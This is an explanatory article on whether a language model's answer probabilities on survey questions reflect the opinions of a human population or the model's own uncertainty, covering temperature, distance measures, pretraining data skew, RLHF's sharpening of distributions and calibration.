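# Whose opinions language models represent, and whether model uncertainty can reflect human subjectivity

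## What it means to ask whose opinions a model's probabilities represent

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by assigning a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. When the text is a survey question, the model assigns some probability to each possible answer, including on questions where people disagree. Some researchers interpret these probabilities as representing the opinions of a human population, while others interpret them as a measure of how unsure the model is.

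It is hard to say whose opinions a model's probabilities represent. Suppose a survey asks how much the government should do to reduce the income gap between rich and poor, and offers four answers: (A) a great deal, (B) a fair amount, (C) not too much, (D) nothing at all. A model assigns these answers probabilities of 55, 30, 10 and 5 per cent.

Those figures could be shares of a population, so that about 55 people in a hundred would choose "a great deal" and five would choose "nothing at all". This reading is incomplete until the population is specified. It might be American adults, the people who write most of what is on the internet, or the workers whom an AI company paid to rate answers. The central question of *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is whose opinions, "if any", a model reflects. In the researchers' account, a model's output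 reflects the internet users who produced the training text, the crowdworkers who gave feedback, and the designers. They did not hold that a model has opinions of its own.

The figures could equally express the model's uncertainty. If the question had been which of four cities is the capital of Australia, 55 per cent on Canberra would look like a shaky guess, not a report that 55 per cent of people favour Canberra. Uncertainty of this kind must be about a fact, and the income question has no agreed correct answer. The model's uncertainty might instead be about which answer most people give, or which answer the developers rewarded in training.

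The figures could also mostly reflect how the question was asked. Models can favour certain positions or letters in a list of options, whatever the options mean. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, left the list of options out of their main test of simulated respondents because of this position bias. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and with the options in a different order. If the probability of "a great deal" drops from 55 to 35 per cent when that option moves from the top of the list to the bottom, a good part of the 55 per cent was due to its position.

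All of this can be partly true of the same four numbers, and the numbers alone do not separate the explanations.

### From a prompt to four percentages

A prompt is the text that a person gives a model. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a trained neural network uses the sequence to compute a score (a "logit") for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, as *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) explains. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For example, if the letters A, B, C and D receive scores of 2.40, 1.79, 0.69 and 0, the powers are about 11, 6, 2 and 1. These add up to 20, so the probabilities are 55, 30, 10 and 5 per cent.

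A real model also gives some probability to tokens that are not answer letters, such as the opening word of a longer reply. The letters might get 44, 24, 8 and 4 per cent, with the other 20 per cent going elsewhere. Researchers then usually drop that 20 per cent and divide the rest by 0.8, which brings back 55, 30, 10 and 5. Santurkar and colleagues did this with their survey questions, and measured the probability of refusal separately where a question explicitly offered that option.

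The system writes text by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the prompt and running the network again. A user who asks the question once therefore sees one answer and not the probabilities.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the softmax formula corresponds to the multinomial logit of discrete choice theory, which economists use to model how people choose among options such as car, bus and train. The probabilities in those models represent human choices, but applying the same formula to tokens doesn't establish whether a language model's probabilities do too.

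The temperature setting changes the percentages without changing what the network has learned. Before the softmax step, the software divides every score by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the scores double, so each power is squared (121, 36, 4 and 1) and the percentages become about 75, 22, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 2 the scores halve, so each power becomes its square root (3.32, 2.45, 1.41 and 1) and the percentages flatten to about 41, 30, 17 and 12. The order of the answers stays the same. At a temperature of 1, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains, the model uses its learned distribution without modification, and close to 0 the top token receives nearly all the probability, so "a great deal" comes out every time. Temperature 1 is therefore arguably the best setting for showing what the model learned, but a company can run its service at another temperature, which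 changes the apparent split of opinion.

### Base models and post-trained models

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. This model has learned to continue documents, so it may follow a bare question with an answer, a second question or the rest of a web page. Researchers who want a survey answer from it therefore write the start of a document in which an answer would come next. Grief-Albert and colleagues used an interview transcript that stops where the participant is about to reply. To simulate a Democrat, they added an earlier exchange in which the participant mentions being one.

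Developers then usually train the base model further, on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions and behaves as an assistant. The products the public uses are post-trained models. Grief-Albert and colleagues could instruct such a model to simulate a participant with a given attribute and return only the participant's answer.

Whose opinions a model's probabilities represent depends partly on whether the model has been post-trained. A base model's probabilities come from the text that its developers collected. Post-training adds the influence of the people who wrote example answers, the people who rated replies, and the company staff who told them what to prefer. Two models that share most of their training can give different distributions of answers to the same survey question, and a finding about one may not hold for the other. Outside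 researchers can often test both the base and post-trained versions of an open model, but Grief-Albert and colleagues note that companies do not release the base versions of the most capable models.

### Three ways to read out a distribution

A researcher can obtain figures like 55, 30, 10 and 5 by three methods.

Token probabilities are the most direct readout. Santurkar and colleagues, for example, took the model's probabilities for the answer letters at the point where the answer would begin and rescaled them to add up to one.

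In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues collected 100 free-text replies to each question and had another language model sort them into the survey's categories.

To get a stated distribution, the researcher asks the model to write down the percentages itself. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) calls this verbalizing the distribution and distinguishes it from a model's ability to produce answers in those proportions.

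The methods can disagree, and Meister and colleagues found that they did so even on a simulated coin toss with the odds given in the prompt. They also differ in what the model is asked to do. A request for percentages normally names a population and asks the model to estimate how its members answer. Token probabilities can be read without any such request in the prompt, and it is then unclear what they represent. Temperature directly affects the counts in repeated sampling, but in a stated distribution it affects only which numbers the model writes.

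### Measuring spread and distance

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. For each answer, one multiplies its probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, then adds up the results and reverses the sign:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The four terms for 55, 30, 10 and 5 per cent are 0.47, 0.52, 0.33 and 0.22, which add up to 1.54 bits. The entropy would be 0 if one answer had all the probability and 2 bits, the maximum for four answers, if each had a quarter. Entropy does not depend on which answer has which share. A model that reversed these shares, giving 55 per cent to "nothing at all" and 5 per cent to "a great deal", would have the same entropy but represent nearly opposite political opinions. Equal entropy in a model and a population therefore shows only that both are equally divided.

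To compare the answers themselves one needs a human distribution. Suppose that a survey finds 35 per cent for "a great deal", 30 for "a fair amount", 20 for "not too much" and 15 for "nothing at all". Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum:

TVD = ½ (0.20 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20

The result ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) interprets it as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match, which here is a fifth.

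Total variation distance does not register how far they would have to move. Santurkar and colleagues objected to it for this reason. If every person in a survey answered "a great deal", a model that always gave "a fair amount" and a model that always gave "not at all" would both score 1, although one is a single step away and the other is at the far end of the scale. They used the Wasserstein distance instead, which multiplies the share that moves by the number of steps it travels. With ordered answers one can compute it from running totals. The model's are 0.55, 0.85 and 0.95, the survey's are 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85, and the gaps between them add up to the distance:

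W = 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.50

In other words, a tenth of the answers would move two steps, from "a great deal" to "not too much", and another tenth would move three, to "nothing at all". Santurkar and colleagues turned the distance into an alignment score by dividing it by its largest possible value, which is 3 for four answers, and subtracting the result from 1. The example would score 0.83. Whether that is high depends on how real human groups score against one another.

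With the measures in hand, one can see how much depends on temperature alone. The distances below come from unrounded figures.

| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) | TVD from survey | Wasserstein from survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, temperature 0.5 | 75% | 22% | 2% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Model, temperature 1 | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 1.54 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Model, temperature 2 | 41% | 30% | 17% | 12% | 1.86 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
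| Invented survey | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 1.93 | 0 | 0 |

This model looks like a fair sample of the public at temperature 2 and like a partisan at 0.5, though its training and the question are the same in both rows. A study that reports a distance without the temperature omits a setting that can determine the result.

The choice of population matters as much. Suppose the invented survey covers two groups of equal size, one splitting 55, 30, 10 and 5 across the four answers and the other 15, 30, 30 and 25. Their average is 35, 30, 20 and 15. At temperature 1, the model is at a total variation distance of 0 from one group, 0.20 from the public as a whole and 0.40 from the other group. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that speaking of one human distribution is a simplification, because the overall figures may represent none of the subpopulations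 inside them. Even the perfect match would not prove that the model's figures came from that group, because with four answers and dozens of groups to compare, some will be close by chance.

### The question as Pavlovic and Poesio posed it

Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) discussed both the reading of a model's probabilities as the spread of opinion in a population and the reading of them as the model's own doubt. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, they compared a model's output distributions with the judgments of people who labelled offensive and abusive texts, and treated the distributions as opinions. They added that others commonly view the same outputs as model uncertainty, and cited Baan and colleagues, who described how researchers evaluate the same distribution under either reading. They wrote that assuming models reflect human opinions "may be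 limiting", and called for research on "how human subjectivity affects model uncertainty".

The wording can be read as more than one question. Elsewhere, the paper asks about the relationship between the variance in human opinions and model uncertainty, and it suggests studying how disagreement over social and cultural values affects a model's overall uncertainty. A relationship may be only a correlation. A model might spread its probability on questions that divide people because those questions also tend to be vaguely worded, or because the training text seldom covers them. An effect would mean that if people had disagreed less, and had written less divided text as a result, the model would have spread its probability less. Neither claim requires the actual percentages to match, since human disagreement could widen a model's distribution and still leave it far from the shares of opinion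 in any known population.

### Where the reading matters in practice

Some organisations already use models in place of survey respondents. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, Courtney Kennedy, the center's vice president of methods and innovation, describes companies that ask AI what the public thinks instead of asking the public, a practice sometimes called silicon sampling. Pew itself interviews only real people, though it has tested silicon sampling for research. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups of simulated voters for political campaigns. Imam, the founder of a company that sells such simulations, applied a model to the planned closure of a metro line. It predicted that 11.8 per cent of affected riders would drive, travel less or shift their hours, while a conventional estimate based on travel time alone gave 9.3 per cent. The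 forecast cannot be checked yet because the closure has not happened.

All these uses require the percentages to be shares of people. If a figure of 55 per cent partly reflects the model's uncertainty, a campaign that reads it as 55 per cent support is mistaken, and simulating more respondents will not correct the error. The spread of the answers can be wrong as well as the average. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

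Researchers and companies also use models in place of paid human annotators, to label posts as offensive or not. Suppose that a model gives "offensive" a probability of 55 per cent. If the figure means doubt, a careful human can settle the matter, but if it means that readers are divided, that human will only add one more opinion, and the division itself should be recorded. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) treats variation in a model's labels as a problem of reliable measurement. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026), the model should instead predict the annotators' majority label and attach a confidence score, between 0.5 and 1, that reflects how much they disagreed. Under that scheme, the model should give a divisive post a low score even when it predicts the majority label. Someone who expects confidence to track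 accuracy would count that low score as a fault.

People also consult assistants on contested matters. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of American adults do so for election information, and most of them have asked about candidates or issues. An assistant normally shows each user one answer. At a temperature near 0, the model in the example would tell every user that the government should do a great deal about income gaps, and no user would see the other answers, which hold 45 per cent of the probability. At temperature 1, different users would get different answers at random. Santurkar and colleagues argue that any response to a subjective question, even a refusal, encodes an opinion and can shape the user's later beliefs. Whether the assistant should show the spread of probability, and with what label,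 depends on what the spread represents, such as disagreement among people or the chance that the answer is wrong.

The evidence comes from theory about training, comparisons with opinion surveys, tests on texts that annotators label differently, correlations between human and model uncertainty, and controlled experiments on training and on how probabilities are read from the model. Surveys and annotated texts can be used to measure how closely a model's probabilities match the responses of a specified group of people, but explaining what produces the spread in those probabilities requires theory and experiments.

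## What the training process implies about the people behind the probabilities

The theoretical case for treating a base model's probabilities as shares of a population rests on how developers train it to predict the next token. After each prediction, software computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 1 bit if that probability was 50 per cent and 6.6 bits if it was 1 per cent. Over many predictions, the software adjusts the network to lower the average penalty, which researchers call log loss or cross-entropy.

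### Why log loss favours the frequencies in the text

Suppose that the corpus, the collection of training texts, contains 1,000 passages that ask the same yes-or-no question in the same words. In 700 of them the next word is "yes", and in 300 it is "no". Nothing before the answer shows which kind of passage it is, so the model has to give "yes" the same probability q in all of them. Its average penalty is

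L(q) = −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂ (1 − q)

The average loss is 2.00 bits at q = 0.99, because each of the 300 "no" passages has a loss of 6.64 bits. It is 1 bit at q = 0.5 and 0.88 bits at q = 0.7. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which only q = 0.7 satisfies. If developers scored only the model's top guess, putting 51 per cent on "yes" would score as well as putting 99 per cent on it, so training would not push the model towards the 70–30 split.

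Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, state the general result. For any context, write p for the true frequencies of the next word and q for the model's probabilities. Then

average penalty = H(p) + Σ p log₂ (p/q)

The first term is the entropy of the text, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The average penalty is therefore lowest only when q matches the frequencies in the text.

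Saunshi and colleagues add that nobody can expect to reach this minimum in practice, because data are finite, optimisation is imperfect and a network can express only some functions. Researchers therefore often reason about models that come close. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) calls a model δ-optimal if, roughly, no other model has an average penalty lower by more than δ. This is a weak guarantee for survey research, because a model can come very close on average and still be badly wrong about a particular opinion question. Suppose that one prediction in a million concerns that question, and that the model gives "yes" a probability of 99 per cent when the answer is "yes" in 70 per cent of the texts. The error raises the average penalty on those predictions by 1.12 bits, but it raises the average over all predictions by only about a millionth of a bit.

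Network design may also distort frequencies. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) analysed recommender systems built on the transformer network design, which language models also use. In their theoretical model, small differences in how often items occur can produce disproportionate differences in how often the system shows them, even when developers have trained it correctly on past choices. They expect similar risks in other systems that generate output step by step, but they did not study opinion questions.

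The result also covers only contexts that occur in the corpus. A pollster's question followed by lettered options is unusual in ordinary writing, and where that layout does occur, the next letter may come from an examiner's answer key. When a prompt is not in the corpus, the model has to generalise from similar texts. The researcher's choice of format helps determine whether those texts are records of people giving their views, as with an interview transcript, or exams, as with a multiple-choice sheet.

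### A population of texts, not of persons

Suppose all the assumptions hold and the model gives "yes" a probability of exactly 70 per cent. The training data could consist of 70 "yes" texts from each of 10 people and a single "no" text from each of 300 others. Then 700 of the 1,000 texts would be "yes" texts, but a pollster who reached every author would find that only 10 of the 310, about 3 per cent, say yes. The model's figure would match the share of texts but overstate the share of people by about 67 points. More data of the same kind would not help, because log loss weights each author by the amount they wrote and gives no weight to people who wrote nothing.

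The same model might still give the right figure if asked to state the distribution. If the corpus included a news report that 3 per cent of these authors say yes, the model could have learned that as a fact. The corpus contains texts both by people and about people, and the readout affects which matter more.

Real writing online is about as lopsided as the example. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* found that the most active 25 per cent of users produced 97 per cent of all tweets by American adults between June and September 2021. The median user in that group posted 65 times a month, while the median user among the rest did not post at all. This need not bias the opinions, and Pew found that frequent and infrequent tweeters were fairly similar apart from age. But 77 per cent of the frequent tweeters said they used the site to express their opinions,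 compared with 29 per cent of the others.

Many websites in training corpora belong to organisations, which an opinion poll would not interview. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They classified three quarters of the sites as belonging to organisations. Most of the sites they could locate were American or British, partly because the study covered only English text. Among individuals, the largest group of occupations was in the arts, design, entertainment, sports and media.

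### What developers keep

Developers commonly apply "quality" filters to the text they collect before training on it. Some filters score a page by its similarity to a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or the pages that Reddit users link to. A filter can change the model's target even if nobody's opinion changes. If it keeps 90 per cent of the 700 "yes" texts in the example and 60 per cent of the 300 "no" texts, 630 and 180 remain, and the frequency of "yes" rises from 70 to 78 per cent.

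Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters over their websites to see whose pages they would remove. Filters that used pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia as their standard of quality gave high scores to news and media sites. One program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a first test for English. However, the filters generally kept more pages by individuals than by organisations, and the researchers found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. An earlier study, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), found that the filter OpenAI used for its model GPT-3 favoured authors from urban areas and from places with better-educated residents and more expensive homes.

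The remaining data has a measurable political slant. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the data behind three models with open training corpora and had other language models classify each document. Only about 5 per cent of the pre-training documents were politically engaged, and among those, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The researchers then tested the models on 239 policy statements, collecting 2,160 answers per statement across different wordings. Over eight policy issues, the average correlation between the models' stances and those in their training data was 0.88.

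The log-loss argument predicts these correlations, but they are weaker support for it than they appear. Each is calculated from eight points, and a model can correlate perfectly with its data while expressing every position far more strongly. The pre-training corpora also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably have matched another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations do not show that changing the data would change the model.

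Corpora also mix text from different years. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models whose training text ran to 2024 or 2025 with a 2019 survey, and could not tell whether the models represented one period or a blend. Training with log loss probably produces a blend when the prompt gives no hint of the date. If 40 per cent of 10,000 texts from 2010 support a policy, and 70 per cent of 30,000 texts from 2024 do, the combined frequency is 62.5 per cent, which matches neither year.

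### What people publish and what they tell a pollster

Even with one text per person, the corpus would record only what people chose to publish. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) studied this on Reddit in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*. On a large forum for American politics, 74.4 per cent of the shared content was liberal, while 58.6 per cent of active members described themselves as liberal. The comparison is rough, because members must post links and the researchers classified these by the news outlet's leaning. They also collected 439 survey responses from members of twelve political forums. Members who believed their view was in the minority stayed silent 72.1 per cent of the time, and were half as likely to post as those who believed they were in the majority.

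If the 41.4 per cent of members who are not liberal halved their posting, the liberal share of posts would rise from 58.6 to 73.9 per cent, almost the observed figure. The match may be luck, because the two results come from different questions and groups, but a reduction in posting of this size could account for the whole gap.

Other studies point to similar distortions. In *Silence and Noise* (2026), social media users reported that their public posts differed from their private beliefs, and 29 per cent said that they amplified their true opinions. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021) compared tweets with surveys on Donald Trump, masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Where the two differed, the tweets were consistently more liberal. People also tended to tweet around events, whereas the surveys ran at regular intervals. A base model that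 matched its corpus exactly would reproduce these distortions.

### What preference training does to the distribution

Training on example answers still uses next-token prediction, so the log-loss argument applies again, but to a much smaller population of texts. In the example answers that Ceron and colleagues examined, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1, though only 2.6 per cent of the documents leaned either way.

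Preference training follows, and its objective is different. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two replies to a prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a score r. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the usual formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

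The developers then train the language model to earn high scores while staying close to the model they started from, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Let p(y) be the starting model's probability of reply y and q(y) the new one. The training maximises

J = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, and β sets how much each unit of it costs. Because the new probabilities must add up to 1, one adds a multiplier λ for that condition and sets the derivative for each reply to zero:

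r(y) − β ln [q(y)/p(y)] − β + λ = 0

Solving for q(y), and collecting everything that is the same for all replies into one constant Z, gives

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

So the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). Z cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so training multiplies the old odds by exp(reward gap/β). Suppose the starting model gives "yes" 60 per cent and "no" 40 per cent, "yes" scores 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. The old odds of "yes" are 1.5 to 1 and exp(0.2/0.1) is 7.39, so the new odds are 11.1 to 1, or about 92 per cent "yes" and 8 per cent "no".

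This takes little agreement among raters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 means that they preferred the "yes" reply in only 55 per cent of comparisons. The table shows the optimum for other levels of agreement, with the same 60/40 starting split.

| Comparisons in which raters prefer "yes" | New probability of "yes", β = 1 | New probability of "yes", β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 17% |
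| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 55% | 65% | 92% |
| 60% | 69% | 99% |

At β = 0.1, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, so a slight majority becomes near-unanimity. The resulting 92 per cent matches no group of people in the example, where the share is 60 per cent of texts and 55 per cent of raters' choices. If raters are evenly divided, the original split in the texts does not change.

Real training stops short of this optimum, and the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, so the table shows a tendency but does not predict how any product will behave. The reward gap may also have nothing to do with the question, because raters compare whole replies and might choose the "yes" reply for being longer or more polite. *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), a set of university lecture notes, warns that a reward model learns these preferences too.

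### Whose judgements enter the reward

The group of raters can be small. According to the same lecture notes, OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a 2022 model, after screening them and giving them written guidelines on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines human judgements, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a system may say. They find that it falls short of established survey standards, including those for defining the population and combining answers. A pollster decides whose opinion to measure and then samples those people, but a company that hires raters for their ability to follow instructions has not sampled any public. Survey interviewers also try not to suggest an answer, whereas D'Alonzo and colleagues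 point out that companies tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour. If a guideline tells raters to prefer balanced replies on abortion, their choices show how well they applied it, and the reward largely reflects the opinion of the staff who wrote the guideline.

D'Alonzo and colleagues also object that developers filter out disagreements among raters or collapse them into one label. For example, if five raters judge each pair, 55 per cent of raters lean towards "yes", and the company records only the majority's choice, then "yes" wins 59 per cent of the recorded comparisons. By the formula above, with β at 0.1, the optimal probability of "yes" rises from 92 to 98.5 per cent.

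Some raters' choices may not express an opinion at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies to raters a long-standing worry about surveys, that people with no view on a matter will make one up when asked. Preference labels can also come from other models, or from a mixture of people and models, and *Natural Language Processing* (2026) cautions researchers against describing automatic labels as human judgements. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) notes that human annotation is expensive and describes a cheaper method that pairs replies from models of different sizes in the same family. Opinions in model-generated labels come indirectly, from whatever shaped the models.

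### One character instead of a population

A rival account holds that a post-trained model speaks as a character, so its probabilities are not shares of any population, even a distorted one. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) observe that predicting a forum discussion requires predicting what each participant would write. They argue that a base model therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite earlier proponents of the idea, including Shanahan and colleagues, who in 2023 described the behaviour of chatbots as role play. On this view, 92 per cent on "yes" is an estimate of what a helpful, well-read assistant would answer, and the other 8 per cent does not represent people who disagree.

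In the formal statement of the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. Personas likely to have written the example gain weight, and the others lose it. This update is Bayes' rule, and like the KL result, it multiplies an old probability by a factor and rescales. The two differ in what they reweight, and when a persona gains weight, all its opinions gain weight too.

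Suppose that a base model simulates a careful professional 30 per cent of the time and a forum regular 70 per cent, and that they answer "yes" to the question about income gaps with probabilities of 80 and 50 per cent. The model then answers "yes" 59 per cent of the time. Developers train it on polite help with computer code, which the professional is ten times as likely to write. The model now simulates the professional 81 per cent of the time and answers "yes" 74 per cent of the time. No training example mentioned income and the reward did not depend on anyone's opinion about it, so the shift here comes entirely from which kinds of people write politely about code.

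In some experiments, training a model on one subject changed its answers on another. Marks and colleagues cite a model that other researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It then sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. In a test of their own, they used a prompt in which a coin landing heads would lead to a harmless task and tails to a harmful one. The prompt stopped just before the result. In one version, the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The base model typically produced each about half the time, as expected from text about fair coins.

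The coin test is good evidence that post-training can move probabilities away from the frequencies in text, but it is less clear evidence for a persona. Training against harmful content might make "tails" less likely without involving a persona. The toss also came in the user's part of the dialogue, where the model was not writing as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains. They also say that post-training leaves a distribution over Assistant personas, not one consistent persona, so some spread in the answers would not refute their account.

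Grief-Albert and colleagues use the account to suggest why post-trained models give less varied answers when simulating a population. The model may be simulating an assistant who is simulating a Democrat, so every answer has to pass through the assistant character. They add that post-training might instead reduce entropy without involving a persona, and they don't choose between the two explanations.

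A single question cannot show whether the shift from 60/40 to 92/8 came from a reward gap, a change of persona, or sharpening equivalent to a temperature of about 0.17. But sharpening never changes the order of the answers, so it cannot alone explain a case where "yes" led before post-training and "no" leads afterward. The reward account makes a more exact prediction. Across many questions, the change in the logarithm of the odds should equal the reward gap divided by β, and should be zero where the gap is zero. Researchers could check this on a model whose developers have published the reward model. The persona account instead predicts that opinions will shift together, in combinations that certain kinds of people hold, even when the training data do not address them.

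Researchers could also test the log-loss argument directly by training one small base model on a corpus containing all 1,000 texts from the earlier example, and another on a corpus with only one text from each author. The first should give "yes" a probability of about 70 per cent, and the second about 3 per cent.

Researchers could distinguish a population from a character by having the model fill in the same two-question survey many times, with its first answer in view when it reaches the second. If half of a population says yes to both questions and the other half says no to both, a model that represents that population should answer yes-yes in half the runs and no-no in the other half. A single character who is undecided on each question separately would produce all four combinations equally often. Both would give 50 per cent "yes" on each question, so researchers could not tell them apart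 by comparing the model's answers with survey results one question at a time.

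## Model doubt and human disagreement as two readings of one distribution

Even if training brings a model's probabilities close to the shares of opinion in a population, a researcher can still interpret those probabilities as the model's confidence in its answers. Baan and colleagues described how researchers test each interpretation and argued that using a single distribution for both is limiting.

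### Two tests of the same probabilities

Write f(k; x) for the probability that a model gives to label k for input x, which might be a survey question or a post to classify. The model's prediction is the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If confidence shows how likely the prediction is to be right, then for every value q

Pr(prediction is correct | confidence = q) = q

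This is the condition for calibration. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9, for example, 90 should be correct. Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, where each bin b counts in proportion to the number of predictions in it, n_b out of N:

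ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

If the probabilities are instead shares of people, then for every input x and every label k

Pr(a person chooses k | input is x) = f(k; x)

To test this, researchers need several people's answers to each input. They compare the distribution of those answers with the model's probabilities, using a measure such as total variation distance.

The calibration condition concerns only the top label and averages over many inputs, so a model can meet it while misjudging every input. Suppose readers all agree that 60 of 100 posts are offensive and the other 40 are harmless. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 60 per cent on every post is right 60 per cent of the time, so its ECE is zero. But its total variation distance from the readers is 0.4 on each offensive post and 0.6 on each harmless one.

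A model can also match human disagreement exactly and still appear poorly calibrated. Suppose readers split 60–40 on every post and the model gives exactly those shares. If researchers count the majority label as correct, the model is always right but only 60 per cent confident, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4. It looks badly underconfident because it matches the readers. Baan and colleagues pointed out this problem with ECE in 2022. If researchers instead check each prediction against one randomly chosen reader, the model is right 60 per cent of the time and its ECE is zero. In general, a model that gives the right shares for every input is calibrated against randomly chosen people, but a model can be calibrated in this way without giving the right shares.

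Common explanations of calibration don't distinguish model doubt from human disagreement. In one that Baan and colleagues quote, an event to which a model gives a probability of 70 per cent should occur 70 per cent of the time. The "event" could be that the model is right or that a person chooses a certain label. Baan and colleagues also observe that developers usually train text classifiers on one label per text and give the model no incentive to represent doubt about its own correctness. In their view, the resulting probabilities may reflect variation in labels, but they were not designed to show when the model is wrong.

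Baan and colleagues connect the two interpretations to the statistical distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduced to many machine-learning researchers. On this account, model doubt is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data or a better model can reduce. Human disagreement is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the thing being predicted and remains however much the model learns. If half of all readers find a joke offensive, even a perfect model cannot reliably predict which answer the next randomly chosen reader will give.

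### Two models that both answer 50/50

Suppose two models give "yes" a probability of 50 per cent on the same yes-or-no question. One has learned from good surveys that people split evenly. The other has learned nothing about the question and treats every share of "yes" from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which averages out at 50. Both answers have an entropy of 1 bit.

To separate disagreement from ignorance, write θ for the share of people who say yes and H(θ) for the entropy of a population with that share. The usual decomposition is

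H(average θ) = average of H(θ) + ignorance of θ

The average of H(θ) is the disagreement that the model expects among people. The remainder, which researchers call the mutual information between the answer and θ, is the uncertainty that would disappear if the model learned the share. For the informed model, θ is certainly 0.5, so the whole bit is expected disagreement. For the uninformed model, one averages over all possible shares:

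∫₀¹ [−θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂ (1 − θ)] dθ = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits

Only the other 0.28 bits are ignorance, even though the model has no information. The amount is this small because most possible shares involve a good deal of disagreement. Even an 80–20 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits.

The whole bit is ignorance only if the model predicts that everyone agrees but finds the two answers equally likely. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that puts the chance that a patient needs a cast at 50 per cent. It might do so because the X-ray is ambiguous, or because it cannot tell a clear case for a cast from a clear case against one.

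| What the model believes about the share of "yes" | Expected disagreement (bits) | Ignorance (bits) | Chance that two people agree | Probability of "yes" after one person says yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 50% | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Any share is equally likely | 0.72 | 0.28 | 67% | 67% |
| It is either 0% or 100% | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

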